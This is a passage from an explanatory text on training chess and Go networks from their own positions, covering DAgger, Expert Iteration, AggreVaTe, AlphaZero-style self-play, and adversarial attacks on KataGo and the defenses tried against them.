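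With the simple noise DART uses for discrete actions, only the noise rate depends on the learner, and the noisy moves are still random. DART also measures the learner's errors in states that the noisy expert reaches, so it can miss weaknesses that appear only in the learner's own games. Random patterns of noise worked well in the walking simulations, where small pushes in different directions may need much the same correction. There is no reason to expect this in chess, where moving a bishop one square further can change the result of the game.

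Only games in which the network chooses moves can supply data that contains its characteristic mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues, for example, use randomized openings only for their first batch of games, to spread it over different stages of play. Every later game starts from the normal position, and the network being trained plays it from the first move.

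## Relabeling the network's own positions with an engine

In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the learner chooses the moves during play. An expert then labels each position the learner reached with the move the expert would have made.

### DAgger step by step

The algorithm works in rounds.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. In round *i*, carry out the task several times. At every step, the expert chooses the action with probability β(*i*), and the learner chooses it otherwise.
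3. For every state visited, record the action the expert would take there, even if the learner took a different one.
4. Add these pairs to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy on the whole collection by ordinary behavior cloning.
6. After N rounds, return whichever policy did best in validation.

The mixing schedule β usually starts at 1, so the first round is plain behavior cloning on the expert's own runs. In the simplest version, β then drops to 0 and the learner makes every choice from round 2 on. β can also fall gradually, for example by half each round, so that the expert's help keeps the runs relevant while an early policy trained on little data may still reach states that a better policy would never visit. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds goes to zero. Even a small β affects many runs, though: at 1%, about a third of 40-step runs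 contain at least one action by the expert.

Keeping the data from earlier rounds stops the policy from swinging back and forth between mistakes, because it has to handle the situations from every round. A driving network trained only on its latest runs might learn to steer away from the right edge of the road, forget how to avoid the left edge, and drift there in the next round.

The last policy isn't necessarily the best one, which is why step 6 compares them. The reason lies in the proof. Each round tests the current policy on the states it reaches, before it has trained on them. If the training method has "no regret", the average loss over these tests approaches ε(N), the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class could achieve on all the collected states. At least one policy must do as well as the average. That policy has a low error rate on its own states, so the earlier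 uTε bound applies to it:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε(N) + a constant

This takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't shaped like that as a function of its parameters, so the theorem is only a guide for the networks discussed here.

The guarantee would be weak for chess anyway. The constant is harmless in a long task where every step has a cost, but a chess game has only one point to lose, and the constant shrinks slowly with more rounds. With 40 moves, u equal to 1 and an expert that acts only in the first round, one part of the bound is 80/N, so lowering that part to 0.1 takes 800 rounds. And if ε(N) counts every disagreement with Stockfish, the middle term is far above 1, as it was for behavior cloning. Evidence for using DAgger in chess therefore has to come from experiments.

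### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear model learned to steer from a small image of the screen. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 labeled images.

With behavior cloning, adding laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the person's laps were all very similar and hardly ever included a recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method that picks at random among the policies from all rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

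The second test used Super Mario Bros. Its expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate future actions exactly, which made it more like Stockfish than a human driver. The learner had only features of the screen image and its own last few actions. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labels. The score was the distance Mario covered, in stages that averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

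Behavior cloning again stopped improving as the data grew. Its Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to escape. DAgger's Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert labeled those states and Mario learned to jump free. It covered 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 when β halved every round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario early on, so the runs produced more varied data instead of thousands of copies of one stuck position.

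A third test resembles Kääriäinen's example. The learner reads a handwritten word letter by letter and uses its guess for the previous letter as an input. It identified 82% of letters without this input, 83.6% after training with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger.

The kart and Mario results are plotted against total training data, so DAgger's advantage didn't come from having more labels. But the learners were linear models, and neither game has an opponent who exploits mistakes.

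### Doing the same with Stockfish

In chess, this method could start from a network trained on ChessBench. The network plays a batch of games, Stockfish scores the legal moves in every position where it was the network's turn, and training continues on the old and new positions together. The improved network then plays the next batch. Playing the versions against each other is a better way to choose the final one than measuring their agreement with Stockfish.

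Relabeling covers the position before a blunder as well as the positions after it. When the network takes a poisoned pawn with its bishop, the position just before the capture enters the dataset with a low value for that capture.

The new positions need enough weight to affect what the network learns. ChessBench has about 530 million positions, so a million new ones would make up 0.2% of the total and have little effect if training draws positions uniformly. DAgger's analysis weights every round equally. A chess version could do the same by drawing, say, half of each training batch from the network's own games.

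If a network rates positions rather than moves, its dataset should also include the positions one move away from those in its games, or at least the ones it rated highly. Misjudging one of these positions can cause a blunder even if the position never appears on the board.

The games also have to differ from one another, which takes varied openings or a little randomness in the first few moves.

### Choosing the opponent

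In chess, the positions a network reaches depend on its opponent, so DAgger adapts the network to the opponents it trains against. It should therefore train against the kind of opponent it will face later, such as engines if it will enter engine tournaments. If it will play people, it can train against people or a network like Maia that imitates them.

A copy of the network is the easiest opponent to provide, and both sides of the game supply positions. However, the copy has the same weaknesses. If the network makes a capture that allows its bishop to be trapped, the copy often fails to trap it, and the game then never reaches the positions in which the network has to play on without the bishop. Stockfish would still label the capture as a mistake, but those later positions would go unlabeled.

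Full-strength Stockfish would exploit nearly every mistake the network made. The network would then reach a losing position early in many games, and from there all its moves would have almost the same low value. Stockfish set near the network's own strength should give more positions where the choice of move matters. A mixture of opponents is probably safest, perhaps including a program that searches for lines the network plays badly.

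### What the labels cost

At ChessBench's rate of about 1.5 seconds per position, labeling a million positions takes about 17 days on one processor, or four hours on a hundred. That is far less than the 8,864 processor-days that went into the original dataset. If the network makes 40 moves per game, it needs to play 25,000 games to reach a million positions.

Scoring only the position takes 50 milliseconds, so a million positions take about 14 hours. If the network needs only the best move, a single 1.5-second search chooses better than scoring each move separately does in the same total time. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Stockfish was rated 2935 when it spent 1.5 seconds on the whole position and 2711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each move. A network that learns move values still needs a separate score for each move.

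### Tree search as the expert in Hex

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used DAgger in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulated games per move, and the learner, called the apprentice in the paper, was a neural network that chose moves without searching.

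The first dataset had 100,000 positions, each from a different game played by a faster version of the search, since positions from the same game are closely related. One network was trained on the move the search chose in each position, and another on the share of simulations the search gave to each move. They predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When the search divides its simulations almost equally between two good moves, training on shares doesn't penalize the network much for preferring the second.

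Next, the network played games itself, and the search labeled three more batches of 100,000 positions from those games. The network trained on all four batches was 120 Elo points stronger than the one trained on the first batch. It won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so a single pass of the network played about as well as a search using 10,000 simulations.

That result is impressive, but it may not be due to the network's own positions, because the final network also had four times as many labels. Extra labels of any kind would probably have helped, and Anthony and colleagues don't report results for 400,000 positions from the original source. They chose to generate positions with the network partly because it was faster than the search.

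Their full method, Expert Iteration, also improves the expert. The network's predictions guide the search toward promising moves, the stronger search labels new positions, and the network trains on those labels. The guided search beat the plain search in 97% of games, while doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. If the expert stays fixed, the version that keeps all its data is DAgger.

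Anthony and colleagues also compared three ways of collecting the data. One version labeled 243,000 positions at a time and retrained from scratch on each set. The other two labeled 24,300 at a time, with one training on the latest 243,000 positions and the other on all positions so far. Both did much better than the first version, and keeping all the positions was slightly better than discarding old ones. Frequent small rounds therefore seem better than a few big ones, at least when the expert improves between rounds.

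### Looking for positions where the network fails

A network learns little from many of the positions it reaches, because it already plays them well. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) describes "sharp DAgger", which lets the network play, compares its output with the expert's in every state, and adds a state to the dataset only if the two differ by more than a set amount.

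They tested it on Pac-Man with ghosts that move at random. One network learned to predict, for each direction Pac-Man could take, the best achievable chance of avoiding the ghosts over the next few steps. A model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities exactly, provided the correct answers. In each round the network played 4,000 games, and any state where a prediction was off by more than 0.2 was added to the dataset.

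After five rounds, Pac-Man survived for 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% when it followed the exact calculation directly. With a network trained on the same number of randomly generated states, 226,000, it survived in only 18%. A second network learned to copy an entire tree search that won 87% of its games. This network won 64% of games when trained with sharp DAgger and 15% when trained on equally many random states, although its labels came from the search and so were not exact.

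The gap between 64% and 15% is large, but random states are a weak comparison because they include many arrangements of ghosts and food that no game would produce. Chakraborty and colleagues don't test a network trained on states from the expert's own games (behavior cloning) or one trained on all the states the learner visits (plain DAgger). So the experiment shows that training states should come from realistic play, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using the learner's own play or from selecting its failures.

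Fully labeling only the positions where the network seems to have made a mistake could make the chess version much faster. Stockfish could spend 50 milliseconds on the position before each of the network's moves and another 50 on the position after it, then score all the legal moves only where the winning chances had dropped. The first check takes about 28 hours for a million positions. If it flags 5% of them (an invented rate), the full labels add 21 hours, for a total of about two days instead of 17. Training would have to mix the flagged positions with ordinary ones, because a network trained mostly on its mistakes could get worse at positions it used to handle.

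*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* describes a more elaborate way to find a chess language model's mistakes. The model proposes several moves in a position. If Stockfish finds that all of them lower the winning chances by at least 5%, the procedure adds Stockfish's best move to the list. The model then evaluates the position after each move on the list and chooses a reply. If any of these evaluations or replies is off by 10%, the procedure starts again from the position where the error occurred.

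Unlike in DAgger, most of the labels come from the model. The procedure keeps a position only if looking ahead finds a better move than the model's first choice, and trains the model to give that better move without looking ahead. Stockfish supplies a move only when all the model's candidate moves are poor.

### Do the network's own positions help in chess?

No published study appears to have compared behavior cloning and DAgger in chess using the same number of engine labels. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for the moves it tries instead of copying an expert.

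Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to choose chess moves using Verbalized Action Masking (*VAM*), in which the prompt lists the moves the model may choose. The model answers eight times, and each answer receives a reward based on Stockfish's estimate of the expected score after that move. If none of the answers is the best move, the program removes the moves already tried from the list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds.

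One version of each model trained on 100,000 fixed positions, and another trained on positions from games against Stockfish at its weakest level. The fixed positions led to better puzzle accuracy, while the game positions led to a lower average centipawn loss in whole games. This fits the idea that a network plays best in the kinds of position it trained on.

But the fixed positions were probably puzzles rather than game positions, since each came with a solution move and the set follows the data of an earlier study that trained on chess puzzles. Positions from anyone's games might therefore have improved full-game play as much as the model's own did. The opponent in the test games was also Stockfish at its weakest level, searching to the same depth as in training or slightly deeper. Zhang and colleagues' result is consistent with the case for on-policy data but doesn't isolate the effect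 of using it.

*LMRL Gym* (2023) compared behavior cloning with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on 645 chess endgames that were not in the training data. Cloning won 26% of them, an offline version of PPO won 28%, and online PPO, which also learned from new games it played itself, won 88%. Another offline method reached 69%, so better use of recorded games can account for much of the improvement over cloning. In full games against Stockfish set to a rating of 1200, online PPO's lead over cloning was smaller, and about a fifth of its moves were illegal.

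A direct test would be affordable. Three copies of one ChessBench network could each train further on a million additional positions, all labeled by Stockfish in the same way:

- positions from new Lichess games;
- positions from the network's own games against a fixed set of opponents;
- positions from a different network of similar strength, playing the same opponents.

Labeling would take about 50 processor-days in total. If the second copy beat the first but not the third, the benefit would come from the opponents or the style of play, and any similar network could supply the positions. If it beat both, the benefit would come from the network's own mistakes. The copies should play one another, and Stockfish should measure how much each copy's moves lose in its own games, since the copy that plays worse could easily score higher on puzzles.

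### Labeling costs instead of moves

DAgger in its original form counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that drives off the cliff at once can therefore agree with the expert almost all the time. Similarly, a chess player whose king is under constant attack may have only one legal move on most turns, so a network that gets into such positions will agree with Stockfish very often.

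Their solution, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records the cost of each action it tries. The learner performs the task up to a random step and tries an action there, then the expert takes over until the end. The total cost from that step on becomes the action's label. Training then looks for a policy that chooses low-cost actions, and the data accumulate over the rounds as in DAgger.

For chess, write Q(*s*, *a*) for the expected score if the network plays move *a* in position *s* and Stockfish plays all its later moves, and V(*s*) for the score after the best move. The policy should minimize

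average over its own positions of [V(*s*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

where *a* is the move it plays. Over a game, these losses add up to exactly the network's shortfall, as in the proof of the uTε bound. The corresponding guarantee no longer needs u, because harmless disagreements cost nothing and serious ones count in full.

AggreVaTe's main drawback is that it can need an entire run of the task to label one action, while DAgger gets a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe for refinement. In chess this drawback mostly disappears, because Stockfish estimates the value of a move without playing the game to the end. ChessBench's labels already contain an estimate of Q for every legal move, so relabeling the network's own positions in the same way amounts to running AggreVaTe with as little labeling work as DAgger.

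Ross and Bagnell describe one way to train on such labels, in which the network predicts the value of every action and the action with the highest value is played, much as with the ChessBench move-value networks. Their bound for this approach is very loose. With 30 legal moves and 40 turns, it multiplies the square root of the prediction error by about 440. The average error can also be small when the error on the one move that matters is large.

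### Moves the network can't follow up

Q measures how a move turns out if Stockfish plays the rest of the game, but the network will have to play it. Ross and Bagnell point out this weakness themselves, with another driving example. An expert takes a short road along a cliff, and the learner can't steer well enough to stay on it. A longer road would be safe, but the expert's Q values always favor the short one, so the learner takes it and eventually goes off the cliff.

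In an invented chess example, a sacrifice gives an expected score of 0.80 if the player finds the next three moves and 0.20 otherwise. A quiet move gives 0.65 and needs no special care. Stockfish labels the position with the sacrifice. But a network that finds each of the three moves 70% of the time finds all of them only about 34% of the time, so its expected score from the sacrifice is about 0.41, and it should play the quiet move.

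Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games to predict both the move a player of a given rating would make and the result of the game. They then compared Stockfish's best move with the move that had the best predicted result if a player of that rating finished the game.

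In simulations from 100,000 random positions per rating level, with the network standing in for both players, the second kind of move won more often than Stockfish's move at every level. The advantage was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2400.

Twenty people then played 600 games, each starting from a selected position just after the recommended move. The researchers had picked positions where the model predicted that the move chosen for people would have an advantage of at least 20 points over Stockfish's. For the weakest players, the actual difference was more than 35 points. Players rated under 2000 did significantly better with the moves chosen for people, but the strongest group did equally well with Stockfish's. The model had overestimated how much trouble strong players would have with the engine's moves.

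The small differences in random positions are more relevant to relabeling than the large ones in selected positions. They suggest that Stockfish's labels will rarely hurt a strong network, though they may hurt a weak one more. A network may also misplay different follow-ups than people do, so the exact figures don't apply to networks.

A good reply to the objection is that DAgger also labels the positions after the sacrifice, whereas Narayanan and colleagues' players received one recommendation and then had to manage alone. As the network learns the follow-up, Stockfish's first move becomes the right one for it. In the invented example, this happens once the network finds each of the three moves at least 91% of the time. The simulations with repeated help also support this reply. For players rated 2400, Stockfish's moves were better than moves chosen for their level once the assistant chose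 more than about 5% of their moves. For players rated 800, the threshold was about half.

The objection still holds when the network could not learn the follow-up however much it trained, for example when the follow-up is a long forced sequence that needs search. The labels should then reflect the network's own results. Ross and Bagnell describe an algorithm that does this by swapping the roles, so that the expert or some other source supplies the positions and the learner plays on from them. Such labels are noisy. Narayanan and colleagues finished each game 64 times, which still left a standard error of up to 6 points for a single position. The difference they were measuring was typically 2 points, so they could detect it only by averaging over many positions. A value network trained on the results of the learner's games would smooth out some of this noise.

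### When the aim is to play like a person

Stockfish's labels don't suit a network like Maia, which is meant to play like a person. If Maia loses a piece and reaches a position that its training games hardly covered, Stockfish's best move may be one that no amateur would find. Adding that move to the training data would make Maia stronger and less human.

The right expert for Maia is a person of the strength it imitates. At ten seconds a move, labeling a million positions would take people about 2,800 hours. One answer per position also gives little information, because players of equal strength choose different moves and Maia has to learn how often they choose each. Someone shown a position without the game that led to it may also choose a different move than they would in a game.

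A network that plays people online gets some of these labels from its opponents, who make human moves in positions the network helped bring about. Swapping the colors turns each move into an example for the side the network plays. These examples come only from the opponent's turns, so after the network loses a bishop, they show how people play with an extra bishop, not how they play without one. To fill that gap, the developers could search the Lichess archive of more than 7.5 billion games for people who made the same kind of mistake and kept playing.

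## What self-play's positions correct and what they miss

Relabeling with Stockfish depends on an expert from outside the training process. AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go that DeepMind introduced in 2017, also trains on positions from its own games, but it makes the labels itself by searching with the network it is training. It needs only the rules of the game. Programs trained this way are far stronger than any human at Go, yet amateurs have beaten them by steering the game into positions that self-play rarely reaches.

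### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a policy and a value, and starts with random weights. Training repeats four steps, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes for Leela Chess Zero:

1. The network and Monte Carlo tree search play both sides of many games.
2. For every position in these games, the program records the share of the search's visits that each move received, and later who won the game.
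3. Training adjusts the policy to predict the visit shares and the value to predict the result.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

The search examines one line of play at a time. It starts from the current position and, at each position it has already examined, takes the move with the highest

Q(*a*) + c × P(*a*) × √N / (1 + n(*a*))

Here P(*a*) is the probability the policy gives to move *a*, n(*a*) is how often the search has tried that move in that position, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Q(*a*) is the average value of the positions the search has reached after the move. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search adds that estimate to the average for every move that led there. The search tries a move early if the policy gives it a high probability, but keeps trying it only if the positions that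 follow have high estimated values.

In an example with invented numbers, the policy gives 70% to a bishop's capture of a poisoned pawn and 30% to a quiet move. The search finds the reply that traps the bishop, and the capture's average value settles at 0.2, against 0.5 for the quiet move. With c equal to 1 and 400 lines, the formula gives the capture about 43 visits and the quiet move about 357. The label is therefore 11% for the capture and 89% for the quiet move, and training on it moves the policy away from the blunder.

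As in DAgger, self-play labels positions from the learner's own games. Stockfish doesn't improve along with the network it trains, but in self-play a better network also improves the search that produces the labels, as in Expert Iteration. The early search labels are poor because the search relies on an untrained network. But the results of finished games are correct from the start because the rules determine them, so they provide a reliable training signal.

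In self-play, the learner is its own opponent, so its opponent improves at the same rate it does. This keeps the games close, and no one has to choose an opponent of the right strength. But the opponent also shares the learner's weaknesses.

Self-play's positions are on-policy for the network and search together, but not quite for the network alone. The search acts as the expert and chooses the moves, so DAgger's β stays at 1. If the policy prefers a blunder and the search rejects it, the position before the blunder gets a corrective label, but the positions after it don't come up. A network that later plays without search may reach those positions with little training on them. AlphaZero adds some randomness to its early moves and to its search, so its self-play sometimes includes weaker moves.

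The value output gets much less information from each game than the policy does. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the developer of the open-source Go program KataGo explains that a game provides information about good and bad moves throughout, but only one final result. KataGo compensates by playing more games with the same computing power and using fewer positions from each to train the policy.

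### How much the search adds

Ruoss and colleagues' ChessBench tournament shows how much better the search plays than the network that guides it. They entered AlphaZero and Leela in three forms: the policy network alone, the value network alone, and both networks with a search of 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
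| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 98% against its policy alone, and Leela with search would score about 96% against its own. AlphaZero's policy solved 56.1% of the puzzles without search and 95.6% with it. So a policy that learns to predict the search is copying a much stronger player than itself.

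Part of the gain needs very little search. Choosing moves with the value network alone, searching just one half-move ahead, beat the policy by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

These figures are averages over games from ordinary openings. The search can correct the policy only where the values it collects are a better guide than the policy's initial move probabilities. If the network misjudges every position the search reaches, the visit shares will reflect the mistake, and training on them will reinforce it.

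### Self-play and supervised networks without search

In the same tournament, the 270-million-parameter network that learned from Stockfish's labels was rated 2299. Leela's policy was at 2292 and AlphaZero's at 1777. The margins of error are about 15 points for the first two, so they effectively tied. It would be easy to conclude that human positions with good labels are as useful as self-play, but too many other things differ between these networks:

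- The supervised network rates every legal move, while a policy network runs once per turn. Leela's value network, which also evaluates every option, is a fairer match, and it was 119 points stronger.
- The supervised network learned from Stockfish's move values. With best-move labels it would probably have finished well below 2299, since those labels led to much weaker play in the smaller ChessBench experiments.
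- AlphaZero's networks have 27.6 million parameters, a tenth as many as the supervised one.
- Leela's and AlphaZero's networks receive the game's history, which helps them avoid unwanted repetitions.
- AlphaZero learned from 44 million games. Leela's training data and procedure had not been fully published when Ruoss and colleagues ran the tournament.
- Leela's and AlphaZero's policies have to suggest moves for a search to check, so a good policy for that purpose can afford to rank the second-best move first.

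Even the type of Leela's network is uncertain. Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighboring squares. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a network from the same T82 series, with the same width and depth, as a transformer.

The two self-play policies also finished 515 points apart. Self-play alone evidently doesn't determine how strong a policy becomes.

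DeepMind made a more controlled comparison in its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. It trained two networks with the same architecture, one to predict moves in human games from an online Go server and the other by self-play. The supervised network predicted human experts' moves better. But when both played with search, the self-play network overtook it within the first day of training and ended up much stronger.

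This result is strong evidence for self-play as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the positions. The supervised network learned from human positions with human moves as labels, and the self-play network learned from self-play positions with search visits as labels. A third network, trained on human positions labeled by a strong search, would show how much of the advantage came from better labels.

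### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The best self-play networks should be hard to exploit if self-play covered every kind of position that matters. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training programs solely to beat KataGo, which learns by an AlphaZero-style loop and was the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

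The adversary played its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to KataGo's weights, and it could win only by playing legal moves. Training began against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of games against the latest KataGo network playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass when that ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained another adversary.

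One adversary found the cyclic attack, in which it induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won against KataGo at every search setting the researchers tried.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
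|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but at ten million visits a move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The search evaluates new positions with the same network that evaluates the ring wrongly, so it presumably has to reach positions very close to the capture before its values change.

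Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary, although it beats KataGo, which beats human professionals. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's self-play was evidently far from that ideal.

Copies of KataGo were unlikely to discover the attack by playing each other. Both would have evaluated the ring as safe, so neither was likely to surround it and expose the mistake.

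A person can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15 games on an online server, according to *Human games*. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The unmodified adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary had never trained against either program, and its search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

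### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding the missing positions by starting 0.08% of self-play games in the middle of a cyclic attack. The labels still came from the search and the game results. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo playing with just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games against them at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

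In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo, for which the share of games with such starts had risen to a few tenths of a percent. They also built two defenses of their own.

One defense trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the updated KataGo. KataGo's training data included games from all the earlier rounds. This method resembles DAgger with opponents chosen to expose mistakes.

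The other defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network passes information between neighboring points, so it might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs entirely on its own self-play games and estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

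New adversaries beat all three defenses:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
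| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the cyclic adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. The network from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had trained against, and the separately trained attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. But that attack still won 81% of games at the lower visit setting, using less than 5% of the computing power of the defended network.

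The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolution is the main cause. The transformer lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. *ResTNet* (2024) interleaves convolutional layers with transformer layers, and this design reduced the cyclic attack's success rate well below its usual level of about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable.

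In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says the same shape often occurs in ordinary games, where the rule against repetition doesn't matter and the gift is harmless. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when that rule changes. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the mistakes in cyclic attacks.

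A network can fail on a shape that is common in its training data if the detail that makes the shape dangerous is rare there. Counting similar-looking training positions would not reveal this weakness.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's public training run began in 2020 and was still going in July 2026. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers had contributed about 95 million games by then, and a large new network had started playing some of the self-play games in April. That summer, the project released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks make fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

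David Wu, KataGo's developer, discussed the problem on the podcast *All Things Go*, in an undated conversation that Go Magic published in edited form. He said the network now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because its training has included many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since the network can still misevaluate a large enough ring with the right combination of details.

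No one appears to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a newly trained adversary. The May 2024 result, 56% at 65,536 visits, is the latest such figure. The newer networks may be considerably safer, but two earlier rounds of repairs also looked successful until someone trained a new attack. Switching to a transformer also didn't protect the program that Tseng and colleagues built.

KataGo also lost a match to a human in 2026, when Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start and extra time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes these conditions as an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances. The loss is therefore mainly evidence about the size of the handicap, and doesn't show whether the cyclic weakness remains.

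### Endgames with known answers

Attacks are designed to find the worst positions. Endgame tablebases allow a more even test of a chess program, because they contain the exact result of every position with only a few pieces. They also avoid the problem with measuring agreement with Stockfish, because every move that preserves the best possible result counts as correct, even when there are several.

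Haque and colleagues compared Leela's moves with tablebases for endgames of three to five pieces, testing an intermediate and a strong network, each with and without search. More training and more search each reduced the errors, but neither eliminated them. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) summarizes a study by Sadmine and colleagues that extended this work by comparing Leela with Stockfish. They focused on positions where mistakes are common, such as those where White has an extra piece and Black an extra pawn, and measured how many centipawns the wrong moves lost.

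The same survey also covers awari, a board game for which researchers have computed perfect play. Two leading programs that had seemed almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. These figures aren't about self-play networks, but they show that judging a program only by its results against similar opponents can be misleading.

An error in a tablebase position doesn't necessarily lose games. Many of these positions would never arise between strong players, so self-play gives the network little practice in them. A program that handles the common positions well may lose almost no games by misplaying the rest.

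A related problem arises when one side is hopelessly behind. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a report on KataGo from the trading firm where the project began, notes that AlphaZero-style programs play extremely badly once every move seems almost certain to lose. The moves then have nearly equal values, so the search has little basis for choosing between them. Training on more of these positions wouldn't help if the labels stayed the same. KataGo also favors moves that improve the score, which encourages good play even when it is losing.

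After a mistake, it is still worth putting up resistance because the opponent may blunder later, but a program that trains only against strong players may never learn how. KataGo's *Extra Networks* similarly warns that one small network, whose training seems to have focused on beating superhuman opponents, may play poor moves when behind or in unfamiliar situations.

### Why better play leaves gaps

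The gaps all arise because self-play draws its positions from the current player's games. As the player and its opponent improve together, both make fewer of the moves that lead to strange positions.

The effect can be very large for positions that require several mistakes. In a hypothetical case where a position arises only after three particular, independent errors, and the probability of each falls from 5% to 0.5% during training, the position becomes 1,000 times rarer. Search makes it rarer still by filtering out many of the errors that the policy alone would make.

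AlphaZero-style programs usually train on a window of recent games, so the strange positions from early training eventually drop out. DAgger in its original form would keep them, but that would only partly solve the problem, because an early network's random mistakes differ from an adversary's strange but purposeful play.

In the same comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer applies this explanation to cyclic groups. They are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them well. Fights involving them also vary in the size of the ring, the number and kind of eyes, the free points around each group, and whether another group is part of the fight. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play contains enough of them for the network to learn them.

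Rarity can't fully explain the failures, however. In the nine-round defense, almost a fifth of the games were against adversaries that used cyclic attacks, and the network still failed against new variations. Humans usually learn from only a few examples. Wu suggests that the network takes a rule that works for ordinary groups and wrongly applies it to rings. For instance, players often judge whether an eye is real by how many of the surrounding corner points the opponent holds, but a group that loops back on itself can live with two eyes that look false by this rule.

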